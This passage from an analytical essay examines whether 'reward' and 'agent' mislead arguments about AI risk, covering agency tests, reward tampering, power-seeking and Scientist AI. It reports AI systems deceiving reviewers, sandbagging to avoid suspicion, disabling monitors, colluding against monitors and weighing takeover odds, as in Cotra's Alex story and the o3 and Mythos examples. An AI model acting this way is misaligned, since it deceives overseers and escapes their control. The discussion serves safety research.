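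*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a stricter test, which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions began to have different effects. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting cheese is

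0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter now moves the cheese, so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and lets the mouse find this out over repeated trials. The two chances swap. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its decision depends on where its actions lead, and it passes the test.

The test can also distinguish an end from a means. The mouse cares about the ice only because the ice affects whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, changes to the ice should stop affecting the mouse's choice. In principle, researchers could use the same design to test whether a model wants a high score for its own sake, by removing everything a high score leads to and then changing how the model can score well.

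MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They take a possible goal, such as getting the cheese, and imagine a range of mice that pursue it with different levels of skill and are otherwise as random as possible. They pick the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one, then measure how much better its predictions are than a coin toss:

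goal-directedness = average log(predicted probability of the chosen action) − log(probability by pure chance)

Suppose a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction then gives an 80% chance that it goes towards the cheese. With natural logarithms, the average log probability of the mouse's choices under this prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting by coin toss gives log 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A system can't score above 0 for a goal that its actions don't affect.

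A low score on this measure could reflect a weak goal or a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy. The researchers also test its measuring skill separately. Suppose, for illustration, that random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill should allow 16.5 cm, and it actually builds 16 cm. Its score is then (16 − 15)/(16.5 − 15), or about 0.67.

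Most of the eight models tested fell short of full goal-directedness, even with five or fewer blocks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The results are therefore weak evidence about the systems of 2026. The tests also used a goal that the researchers supplied, so a high score would show that a model works hard at its instructions, not that it has goals of its own.

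### Can anyone measure agency objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that these measures can't be objective. One of their objections is that any description of a goal can be made more specific, and an experimenter can only test descriptions that someone has thought of. For example, a mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also argue that the calculations become intractable once several agents respond to each other. A mouse that sees another move away from the cheese has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

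Researchers who look inside a system still have to decide what counts as a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss researchers who trained classifiers to tell, from a network's internal activity, whether it had been trained with sparse or dense rewards. The classifiers could be used to detect goals only because the researchers had already assumed that sparse rewards produce goal-directed systems. This matters for Turner's proposal, which relies on researchers finding an internally represented goal.

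The objection shows that a finding about goals is always relative to a description, but some descriptions still predict better than others. If someone moves the cheese to a hundred different places and the mouse finds it every time, "it goes for cheese" is a better prediction than "it goes to the upper right corner", even if we can't say whether the mouse is hungry. Kenton and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own test. They find two agents in a system made of an actor and a critic, since the actor follows the critic's advice while the critic tries to predict reward accurately, but only one agent when they model the same system in less detail.

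Turner's criterion may also be too narrow. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that a system can act intentionally without planning. They compare model-free policies to fast, intuitive human thinking, which psychologists sometimes call System 1. An experienced driver brakes without deliberating, but we still say she braked on purpose. Their concern is partly legal, because offences such as fraud are defined by intent, and a court that refused to find intent in software couldn't apply those laws to it.

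The comparison between the robot and the driver is weakest in how each learned to brake. Markus Schlosser, the philosopher Ashton and Franklin rely on, holds that a habitual action is intentional only if the person once consciously formed a relevant intention. The driver did that when she first learned what the brake was for. A robot trained by REINFORCE to brake may never have been in a comparable state. Still, Ashton and Franklin identify a real gap in Turner's proposal, since a policy made entirely of well-trained habits could pursue something persistently and still not count as agentic under his definition.

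### A thermostat, a chess engine and a language model with tools

Kenton and colleagues applied their test to a thermostat. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Because it doesn't adapt, the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as one. Likewise, they conclude that the reinforcement learning training process is an agent, because retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but that the trained policy generally is not, because it no longer changes.

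The measure from MacDermott and colleagues gives a different result. In a simple model where one setting of the switch always brings the room closer to 20 degrees and the other always takes it further away, a working thermostat scores 0.69, the maximum. After the rewiring, it always makes the wrong choice but still scores 0.69, because the measure treats consistent failure like consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention this property and suggest a version that would give such a system a negative score.

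A chess engine such as AlphaZero is a mixed case. Suppose the rules change so that a player who is checkmated wins. The trained network alone would keep recommending moves that avoid checkmate, so it fails the test from *Discovering Agents*. The whole program would partly adapt, provided someone also updated the rules its search uses. Near the end of a game, the search would find lines that lead to its own checkmate, count them as wins and choose them, with the same weights. Earlier in the game, when checkmate is too far ahead for the search to reach, the program would still depend on estimates learned under the old rules.

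A language model uses tools in a loop run by an ordinary program. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and the model writes a request to use one. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit.

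Suppose the command a coding model normally uses to run tests now also deletes files the model needs. If the model reads a warning about this and switches to another command, it has adapted to a change in the consequences of its actions without being retrained. It therefore passes the test for agency, at least in this case. If nothing in the text reveals the change, the model will keep using the old command, but so would an uninformed person, and the test requires only that an informed system adapts. Kenton and colleagues' 2022 description of trained policies fits a robot that reacts to camera images much better than it fits this model.

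The promise-keeping experiment on o3 came close to this test. The late version broke its promise far less often once it believed that its grader would reward honesty, but the researchers changed that belief by further training, which also changed its weights.

The table shows that the tests give different verdicts on some of these systems. Except for the thermostat verdict and the general remark about trained policies, the verdicts come from applying the definitions, not from the works that proposed them.

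| System | Adapts when it learns that its actions have different effects? (Kenton) | Plans toward a goal it represents? (Turner) | Learns a model, plans with it and acts? (Kosoy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| Chess network without search | No | Unknown without looking inside | Not shown |
| Chess engine with search | Yes, if its rules are updated | Yes | Partly, since developers supply the rules |
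| Language model in a loop with tools | Often | Apparently, in some tasks | Partly, within one task |

The evidence that the language model plans is mostly its written reasoning, where it may list and compare options. This reasoning can be incomplete, as the last section showed, but it is more evidence than Turner could have cited for most policies in 2023.

Some critics would reject the table's last row. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports the view that language models only imitate agency, because they have no goals apart from the prompts they receive. The same model does fix a bug or plan a holiday depending on what someone types. But one version of o3 set aside a user's request for an odd number when it saw that a grader would reward an even one. The prompt contained the information about the grader, but the user never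 asked the model to act on it.

Others object on philosophical grounds. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models lack the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires. On this view, their outputs have only derived meaning, they don't own what they write as commitments, and the randomness in how they pick the next token is not a choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the agency people attribute to them in certain contexts. These arguments bear on whether we can blame a model much more than on whether it will find another way to delete a file when the first command fails, which is closer to Turner's concern.

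### "Agent" as the name of a product

Since Turner wrote his post, "agent" has become the ordinary commercial word for a language model with tools. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects definitions of the term, settled on "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In October 2025 he complained that OpenAI was using a much vaguer definition, "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". Read literally, this would include a program that backs up someone's files every night.

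*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) treats being an agent as a matter of degree, based on how autonomous a system is, and argues that the risks outweigh the benefits at the upper end. This avoids a cutoff for which systems count as agents, but autonomy in this sense depends largely on how much people let a system do without them. Developers can increase it without changing the network by removing a step where someone has to approve an action.

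The product sense differs from both of the older ones. In reinforcement learning, a network that balances a simulated pole is an agent, but nobody would sell it as one today, and it uses no tools. A model trained without reinforcement learning would be an agent by Willison's definition if developers ran it in a loop with tools, though it might perform poorly. A trained policy is therefore only one part of an agent in the product sense, along with a program, some tools and an instruction.

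Turner's complaint about the detective applies here too. A company can truthfully call its product an agent because of how the parts fit together, without knowing how the network works. A reader who then takes the word in the sense used in the risk debate has assumed what Turner wanted people to check. The complaint is weaker here, though, because completing long tasks in a loop is some evidence that a model pursues a goal, while merely having been trained is not.

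### Turner's expectation in 2024

In January 2024, in a comment on his 2022 essay, Turner wrote that he no longer expected "intrinsically agentic policy networks". He thought the most impactful AI systems would be language models combined with tools and scaffolding, the software that manages the model's work. The language models themselves would be "tool AI". In 2023, by contrast, he had guessed that reinforcement learning ties pretrained abilities together into agentic goal pursuit.

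He was right about the form of the products, since the systems that companies sold as agents in 2025 and 2026 are mostly language models with tools and surrounding software. His claim about the networks is less well supported. In a simple loop, the program only passes text back and forth, while the network chooses the next step, detects failures, and determines when the task is finished. If the complete system pursues a goal over a hundred steps, it does so mostly because of the network.

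Some recent behaviour also went beyond what the scaffolding supplied. Claude Mythos Preview submitted a worse solution to avoid suspicion, taking into account how someone might later react to its work. It's hard to describe that, or the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (in the product sense), as a tool doing what its user asked.

Whether Turner was right depends largely on what he meant by "intrinsically". If he meant that a network can't itself pursue a goal once given one, the systems of 2025 and 2026 are strong evidence against him. If he meant that a network has no standing goals that persist whatever the prompt, the evidence against him is weaker. A model does nothing until a program runs it, and users can direct it to almost any task. The strongest evidence for a standing goal is the growing influence of the grader's preferences during o3's training, though satisfying them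 may have been only a means to something else.

Turner also had different evidence available than the critics who say that such models only imitate agents. A language model trained only on text, asked to continue a grandmaster's chess game, predicts the grandmaster's moves, including likely mistakes, whereas AlphaZero tries to win from every position. People who make this comparison think that reinforcement learning moves language models from the first behaviour towards the second. If they are right, Turner's 2023 guess was better than his 2024 expectation.

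### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle think it is a mistake to ask whether a model has agency. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to each other, and sometimes to machines, rather than a property of an individual. The attribution depends on who is observing and on the social and legal setting. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". On this view, claims that AI systems are becoming more agentic make no sense, but researchers can study when people start to treat the systems as agents. In one experiment that Timaite and Castelle cite, some participants saw a chatbot as an agent and others didn't.

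Timaite and Castelle describe agency along two dimensions taken from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and foresee how others will react. Accountability means that others may praise or blame the behaviour, and that the actor has rights and duties connected with it. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All of them included control and purposeful design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any element of accountability, which was an obligation to return favours.

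Their view explains disputes over responsibility, which the other tests leave out. If a self-driving car hits someone, people will argue about whether the person behind the wheel or the manufacturer is responsible, and measuring the car's software won't settle it. Timaite and Castelle suspect that companies benefit from calling their products agents, because the word can shift blame from the developers to the model. Turner worried that "agent" makes people expect too much planning from a network. The concern about blame is a separate reason to be careful with the word, and it would apply even to a system that did plan.

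Timaite and Castelle go too far in calling it incoherent to treat agency as a property of an individual. Whether a coding model switches commands after reading a warning doesn't depend on how anyone regards the model, and two observers who disagree about whether to call it an agent can run the same experiment and get the same result. Timaite and Castelle could reply that this measures flexibility and leaves out accountability, so it isn't agency in their sense. Flexibility is what matters for predicting what the model will do next, but for a court deciding who should pay for files the model deleted, accountability matters at least as much.

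## Which arguments about AI risk change when the words change?

Turner and Ringer wanted new words because they thought the old ones had led people to accept weak arguments about dangerous AI without examining them. Several well-known arguments use "reward" or "agent" where they need a claim about what trained systems are like. In neutral words, a few of their steps no longer follow, and others turn out to depend on evidence that nobody has yet supplied. Some arguments change little when restated this way.

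### Will a system seize control of its reward?

Turner's criticism applies most strongly to the argument that a sufficiently capable system trained by reinforcement learning will take over whatever issues its reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives the most careful version of this argument. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive if someone deployed a capable enough system of this kind.

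Cohen and his coauthors imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, software reads the number from the image, and a program receives it as reward. The program's observations fit two hypotheses: reward equals the number on the box (the "distal model"), or it equals the number that reaches the camera (the "proximal model"). The program can test them by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward is then 1 whatever the box displays, so the distal model is wrong. The program's best plan is then to control what the camera sees for as long as possible. Someone might switch the program off, or a comet might hit the building, so any resources that reduce these risks raise its expected reward.

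The argument has six assumptions:

1. The system forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the proximal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, a system with enough kinds of action available can probably manage it.
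6. An advanced system can probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen accepts that these can fail. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he gave chess as an exception to the third. A chess program would have to form the hypothesis that it runs on a computer on Earth and that its reward comes from a record in the computer's memory. This is so much more complicated than the hypothesis that reward comes from winning that the program would never test it. His earlier paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), describes the same danger and proposes a design meant to avoid it. The system works with an operator in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it gets before the door opens.

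The six assumptions don't explicitly state that the system tries to get reward. Cohen later wrote that the first implies this and regretted not making it clear. In the interview, he describes reinforcement learning as a program that learns how its actions lead to reward and then selects actions to maximize it. A planner with a learned model of its reward fits this description, but a network trained with REINFORCE may not.

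In neutral words, the argument is that a system will try to control the recorded number if it predicts that number, uses the prediction to choose its actions over a long period, and keeps learning from the result. The argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that training produces such systems.

Cohen replied to Turner with the example of a system that faces a series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to work out in the first few attempts what earns reward, and then use what it has learned. Cohen argued that a system that does well in many such settings must be able to pursue reward deliberately, and would discover that the same approach works elsewhere. He added that it doesn't matter whether the system wants reward for its own sake, just as we could predict Edward Snowden's arrest if he tried to enter the White House, whatever his reason for going.

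This is a good argument about systems that observe their reward as they work, like the recurrent network that tracked which lever was giving reward, but a language model in ordinary training doesn't see its score. Working out what counts as success in a game is also different from trying to control the record of that success. People who play for a high score rarely edit the file that stores it. One reader gave the example of a monk who knows narcotics would feel better than any meditation but declines them because they would change what he cares about.

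The experiment with the paper also requires a system that learns during use. Cohen acknowledged that a system that has stopped learning can't test the two models against each other, though he expected most developers to want systems that keep learning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, argues that even if training produced a system that wanted exactly what its reward signal measures, the system would be deadly. The signal is only a sensor reading, and a capable enough system could kill everyone and keep the reading high. Turner replied that the reward signal doesn't have to be safe to maximize, because its purpose is to shape how the network thinks. He added that nobody knows how to make a network care about its reward signal. This reply doesn't refute Yudkowsky's conditional claim, but without evidence that training tends to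 produce systems that want this, there is little reason to treat the danger he describes as the central difficulty.

Yoshua Bengio's argument now depends less on the disputed claim that systems trained on reward will seek it. In 2023 he warned that a system trained to maximize reward could hack the computer that issues it, and would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off. A 2025 paper he wrote with Cohen and others still discusses reward tampering, but also covers systems that learn a goal other than the one their reward was meant to teach. This newer argument would still hold if Turner were right about reward. Quintin Pope, who sides with Turner, also thought a robot might seize its reward button, to protect whatever goals it already had.

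### Does human approval teach deception?

Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes a common argument about RLHF. In this argument, a model acts, and a person gives it reward if they approve. People can be deceived into approving of things they would reject if they knew more, so models will learn to deceive them to get more reward.

The disputed step is the claim that models deceive people to get reward. Ringer replaced the argument with two others. In one, people approve of behaviour they would reject on reflection, and training makes that behaviour more likely. In the other, training gives the model an internal goal that closely tracks human approval, and deceiving people is one way to achieve that goal.

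Invented numbers can illustrate the simpler mechanism. Suppose a coding model has failed at a task. Reviewers give a reward of 0.4 if the model admits the failure. If it hides the failure, they give 1 when they miss the concealment and 0 when they catch it. They catch crude concealment 90% of the time and skilful concealment 10% of the time.

| What the model does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Admits the failure | 0.4 |
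| Hides it crudely | 0.1 |
| Hides it skilfully | 0.9 |

Training will make crude concealment rarer and skilful concealment more common, whether or not the model knows what reviewers are. Honesty gets more reward than skilful concealment only if reviewers catch the latter more than 60% of the time.

In Ajeya Cotra's 2022 story about an AI called Alex, which Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* retells, Alex sometimes hides flaws in its work by disabling the systems that monitor it. Its developers catch some of these cases and give them negative reward. They see less misbehaviour afterwards, but only because training has selected for misbehaviour that they don't notice. This conclusion still follows when the story is told in neutral words. The word "deception" is a little loaded because it suggests intent, and from the neutral version we can predict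 only that answers will mislead people.

Cotra's story ends with Alex permanently taking control to get what it wants. This requires a system that plans across many tasks toward reward or something like it, and the coding example gives no reason to expect one. When Ringer reread Cotra, he was no longer certain that a model would behave well merely to score well. He thought it could, but only after training had somehow made it goal-directed.

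### Does a flawed reward lead to harmful solutions?

If a reward function leaves out something that matters, a system may score well by doing harm. In neutral terms, training strengthens harmful behaviour when the system tries it and scores well. Experiments on coding models have repeatedly shown this. People often make the stronger claim that a system will find whatever earns the most reward, but many trained systems never try the best-scoring behaviour.

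A reader of *Physics of RL* imagined a health assistant that could pose this danger whether or not it pursued reward. Its reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. In the reader's deliberately exaggerated account, an assistant that seizes its reward signal wipes out humanity and builds a fortress around its processors. One that forces the user to exercise prevents anyone from switching it off and kills everyone who might attempt a rescue. Only the assistant that suggests helpful routines, as its designer intended, does no harm.

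The system that forces the user to exercise pursues the user's steps, not its reward signal. If it could raise the signal without the user taking a step, it would have no reason to. Turner's prediction would be correct about this system, but the outcome would be about as bad as if the system had pursued reward.

The reader later added a distinction between systems that plan ahead and systems that don't. The table applies it to both disastrous outcomes.

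| | The system treats its scoring as something it can change | The system treats its scoring as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Behaves well until it can safely seize the reward signal | Behaves well until it can safely take control of the user |
| Doesn't plan ahead | Tampers slightly by chance, scores well, and tampers more | Threatens the user slightly by chance, scores well, and threatens more |

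Systems that don't plan are easier to stop because their bad behaviour has to appear in a mild form before training can strengthen it. A designer who watches the assistant should therefore notice the first threats. A system that plans ahead might give no such warning. For this purpose, foresight matters more than whether the system pursues steps or reward.

### Are there two alignment problems or one?

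Researchers usually treat outer alignment (writing a reward function that captures the designer's goal) and inner alignment (training a policy that adopts that goal) as separate problems. The terms come from the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They are now also used in another sense, and *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* warns that the details differ between the two uses.

Turner rejects the division. He compared a loss function (the number that other kinds of training try to reduce) to a hammer, which helps to build a house but doesn't represent the architect's design. He asked what it could mean for a loss function to be aligned with the goal of writing good novels. It might mean that only a good novel could achieve a low loss, that this holds in some idealized version of the training problem, or that training with this loss in fact produces a model that writes good novels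 when asked. These are different claims, and a developer mostly cares about the last one.

The questionable assumption is that the reward function specifies the goal the policy should adopt. Without it, we have a designer who wants something, a training signal, and a policy that will behave in some way in new situations. Suppose the office owner gives her robot reward for each can it collects, and the robot ends up wanting tidy floors. Her reward function doesn't capture what she wants, as the earlier example of the tipped-out bin showed, and the robot hasn't adopted the goal in the reward function. Both kinds of alignment have failed, even though her office is clean.

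Conversely, if the robot learns to value the reading on its counter, it matches its reward more exactly but leaves the owner worse off. So the claim that developers must solve both problems is wrong.

The two terms still describe places where training can go wrong, and Turner accepts that the division is sometimes appropriate, for example in chess. He also accepts that making the training signal reflect people's goals more accurately might be the best use of extra research effort. He thinks experiments would have to show this, since it doesn't follow from what a loss function is.

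### Do optimal policies seek power?

Turner helped produce one of the best-known formal arguments about AI risk before he changed his mind about reward. In a 2021 paper, he and several coauthors proved that in many environments, for most reward functions, the optimal policy preserves future options, which includes avoiding shutdown.

A simple case shows why. A robot can let its owner switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or it can stay on and choose among nine others. Someone assigns each of the ten outcomes a random reward, drawn in the same way for all of them. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best policy keeps the robot on in nine cases out of ten. With n outcomes available to a robot that stays on, the proportion is

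n / (n + 1)

and it approaches 1 as the robot's options increase.

An optimal policy is by definition one that gets as much reward as possible, and the word "optimal" can easily lead a reader to assume the same of the policy that training produces. A policy trained on reward need not get the most reward possible, and it need not be trying to get reward at all. If the robot's training never included a chance to be switched off, REINFORCE made no update based on that choice, and how the robot behaves when it faces the choice depends on how the network generalizes. Developers also don't choose reward functions at random.

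Turner later wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the paper, because he worried that people might take optimal policies as a practical guide to whether reinforcement learning produces power-seeking. A follow-up paper dropped the requirement that the policy be optimal and considered decision procedures that someone can redirect by changing a parameter. This is closer to real systems, but the result still concerns most settings of the parameter, and training doesn't pick a setting at random. Changing the words doesn't affect the mathematics in either paper, but the forecast about trained systems needs evidence about which policies training finds.

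### Does a learned goal lead to power-seeking or scheming?

Another argument assumes that training gives a system some goal, perhaps an unintended one, but not that the goal is reward. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve if the system is switched off or retrained. The system therefore has a reason to gain power, and to hide its goal until it can gain power safely.

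The important word in this argument is "agent", which suggests that the system has the right kind of goal. Stated neutrally, the argument applies to a system that represents a goal, plans toward it over a long period, keeps it across different tasks, and understands that people might change it. Turner accepts this kind of reasoning and used it to explain why a robot would leave its reward button alone.

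He also used the reasoning to support a more hopeful conclusion. If early training gives an AI a real concern for producing bananas, the AI will try to steer its later training to keep that concern. He thought this argument was reasonably strong but not airtight. However, the same process would protect an unwanted goal equally well. In another of his examples, developers think their AI cares about bananas, but it cares about fruit in general and has only been pretending to care about bananas in particular.

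The argument that an AI might act deceptively can still involve reward when the word "reward" is dropped. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, one participant suggested that an AI with a slightly wrong goal could act deceptively without thinking about reward. Another replied that an AI that wants to keep training from changing its goals has to reason about how training works, including what earns reward. But an AI that worries only about failing a safety evaluation and not being deployed could look well behaved, or hide its abilities, without thinking about reward.

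The conditional argument is therefore just as strong in neutral words. It is uncertain whether trained systems have goals that outlast a single prompt, and the existing evidence comes from a small number of models.

### Are systems without agency safer?

If the danger comes from planning toward goals, developers could try to build capable systems that don't do it. Bengio's 2025 paper proposed such a design, called Scientist AI. It would develop theories to explain its observations and answer questions with estimates of its uncertainty, but would not act to bring about particular outcomes. Bengio hopes people could use it for research and as a check on systems that do act. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

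The main step in the argument for non-agentic AI still holds when reworded, because a system that doesn't plan toward outcomes has no reason of its own to gain power. But "non-agentic", like "agent", can hide an assumption. It may describe what the designers intend, how the network was trained, or what the network does internally, and only the last of these supports the conclusion. Turner warned that a network trained only to predict text might still seek power, so leaving out reinforcement learning doesn't rule that out.

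The risk from a question-answering system also depends on how it is trained. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen said that an AI rewarded for answers that seem true to its operator might learn to manipulate the operator, though his sealed-room design would limit the damage to "the brain of the operator". A system trained to make accurate predictions doesn't have that particular incentive. Cohen was also optimistic about systems that imitate people, because no human has ever taken over the world and an imitator that did so would be making an obvious error.

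Someone could also turn a question-answering system into part of an agent in the product sense. An ordinary program could repeatedly query it for the command most likely to finish a task, then run that command. If the answers are good, the combination will pursue the task competently, although the network only estimates probabilities. A guarantee about the network therefore doesn't cover everything people might build with it.

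### What should developers do differently?

The fixes available to developers depend on which of these arguments applies. If a coding model hardcodes answers out of habit, developers can repair the tests. They have other options if it is working toward a high score, some of which would fail against a schemer.

A system that cares only about reward in the current episode is probably noticeable at first, as Redwood Research argues in *Fitness-Seekers*. In the honest test described earlier, developers could give a model full control over its own training on an isolated computer and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker has little reason to hold back, since it doesn't care what the developers do to it later. For the same reason, it may try to seize its reward in ordinary training before it is capable enough to succeed, whereas a schemer would wait.

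Reward-seekers might also be useful as monitors. Suppose developers have one copy of a model check another copy's work and reward it for reporting misbehaviour. A monitor that cares only about its own reward has no reason to protect the other copy, whereas two schemers with the same long-term goal might cooperate. This advantage disappears when the misbehaviour is too subtle for the developers to recognize even when they look carefully, because the monitor would expect no reward for reporting it. The monitored copy might also persuade the monitor not to report its misbehaviour.

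The risk of a takeover also depends on how long the system thinks an episode lasts. A system rewarded after an hour's work can't easily take over the world in that time. If it regards months of deployment as one episode, a takeover becomes a more realistic way to raise its reward.

Reward-seekers may also take little to satisfy. Redwood Research compares their motive to hunger, which rarely makes people dangerous unless they can't eat without stealing. In its version of Cotra's story, the developers learn that Alex wouldn't risk a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of ending in 0. They give Alex a reward of 1 after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. They also compute the weight update that Alex wants, but they don't apply it to the model they are using. This works only if Alex doesn't care which copy gets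 the update.

If all its unintended wants are of this kind, Alex should leave its developers in control as long as

p < U × c

Here p is the probability Alex assigns to a successful takeover, and c is its confidence that the developers will keep paying. U is the value of the steady payment as a fraction of the best cheap outcome Alex could hope for. With U at 0.99 and c at 0.9, Alex would attempt a takeover only if it thought the chance of success was above 89%. If c fell to 0.5, a chance of about 50% would be enough.

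The same rewards would not secure a schemer's cooperation, because it could accept them and carry on with its plans. If a system has mixed motives, satisfying the ones that are easy to satisfy could make things worse by giving the ambitious ones more influence over its behavior.

Finding out what a model wants is also difficult. The post describes two attempts to use the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly denied having such preferences. In one attempt, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for completing the task, and in the other it rejected both options. The model may have no such wants, or it may have thought that admitting to them would look bad.

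Developers can also lose the advantage by training against the results of honest tests, which may leave them with a distrustful reward-seeker or an influence-seeker. Redwood Research thinks competition makes this hard to avoid, because a company that keeps finding misalignment must deploy the model anyway, train against the warning signs, or fall behind its rivals.

Turner's distinction therefore matters in practice. A developer who treats every model that games its tests as a reward-seeker may rely on honest tests and payments that don't work on models that aren't reward-seekers. The table gives the result for each argument.

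| Argument | Loaded step | Neutral version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system will seize its reward channel | An agent selects actions to maximize reward | A system that predicts its recorded score, plans by the prediction and keeps learning will try to control the record | Falls as a matter of definition; needs new evidence as a forecast |
| Human approval teaches deception | Models deceive people in order to get reward | Reviewers sometimes score misleading answers highly, and training makes such answers more common | Unchanged for misleading answers; needs new evidence for planned deception |
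| Flawed reward yields harmful solutions | The system finds whatever earns the most reward | Training strengthens harmful behaviour that the system tries and that scores well | Unchanged |
| Developers must solve outer and inner alignment | The reward function states the goal that the policy should adopt | The designer, the training signal and the policy can differ, and what matters is how the policy behaves | Falls as a requirement; still useful for describing errors |
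| Optimal policies seek power | Training produces optimal policies | For most reward functions, the policies that would earn the most keep their options open | Theorems unchanged; forecast needs new evidence |
| A learned goal leads to power-seeking or scheming | An agent has a lasting goal | A system that plans toward a lasting goal has reason to gain power and hide its intentions | Reasoning unchanged; needs new evidence that trained systems have such goals |
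| Systems without agency are safer | A system designed to be non-agentic has no goals | A system that doesn't plan toward outcomes has no reason of its own to seek power | Reasoning unchanged; needs new evidence about each network and how people use it |

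## Do the replacement words lead to clearer reasoning?

Restating an argument once in neutral words can expose a missing step, and anyone can do that while still saying "reward" and "agent" the rest of the time. Turner goes further and wants people to change the words they habitually think in. AI researchers have argued about this kind of proposal before.

### McDermott's advice

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", a paper about bad habits in his field. One was the "wishful mnemonic", which Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, describes as naming part of a program after what its author wants it to do rather than what it does.

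McDermott had no objection to naming code by its purpose when programmers already knew how to achieve it, as with a routine called SORT. But nobody in 1976 knew how to make a program understand English, so a researcher who named his main loop "understand" was assuming what he had set out to show. McDermott advised him to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could convince anyone, including himself, that it implemented some part of understanding. The researcher could also pick a name that describes the mechanism, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER.

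Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* describes a test from the same paper. Some programs of the time stored knowledge as links between labels, such as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). If we rename STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the program seems to know much less. Yudkowsky adds that if someone scrambled all the labels, nobody could work out what they had been.

We can do the same to the REINFORCE update:

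θ ← θ + α G0034(a) ∇log π(a)

The formula still shows everything the algorithm does with the number labeled G0034. A reader who had never heard this number called reward could work out that it changes how likely each action is, but would have no reason to expect the trained system to want it.

"Agent" has much the same problem as McDermott's "understand", because it can imply that a network has an ability nobody has yet found in it. With "reward", engineers know exactly what the number does in the update, but the word misleads people about the resulting policy. Turner's "cognition-updater" follows McDermott's second suggestion by describing a mechanism, but it isn't quite neutral. The two-action network from the earlier example has two adjustable scores and nothing most people would call cognition. "Update multiplier" would describe the number better in REINFORCE, but it would be wrong for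 Q-learning, where reward is part of a prediction target.

McDermott also warned against changing words too freely. He thought the behaviourists, psychologists who studied behaviour without reference to thoughts, had ruined words such as "learning" and "response", and wrote that as a result they "play happily in a dream world, internally consistent but lost to science."

### Turner's list of suggestive names

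In 2024, Turner published a post on his website, TurnTrout, that quotes McDermott at length, including the warning about the behaviourists. It then lists terms that Turner thinks distort people's thinking about AI, some of which are in the table.

| Term | Technical meaning | What Turner thinks the term wrongly suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The number used to compute updates | Something attractive to whoever is making the decisions |
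| Expected reward | An average weighted by probabilities | A system that has expectations, and perhaps consciousness |
| Agent | A system trained by reinforcement learning | A system with a will of its own |
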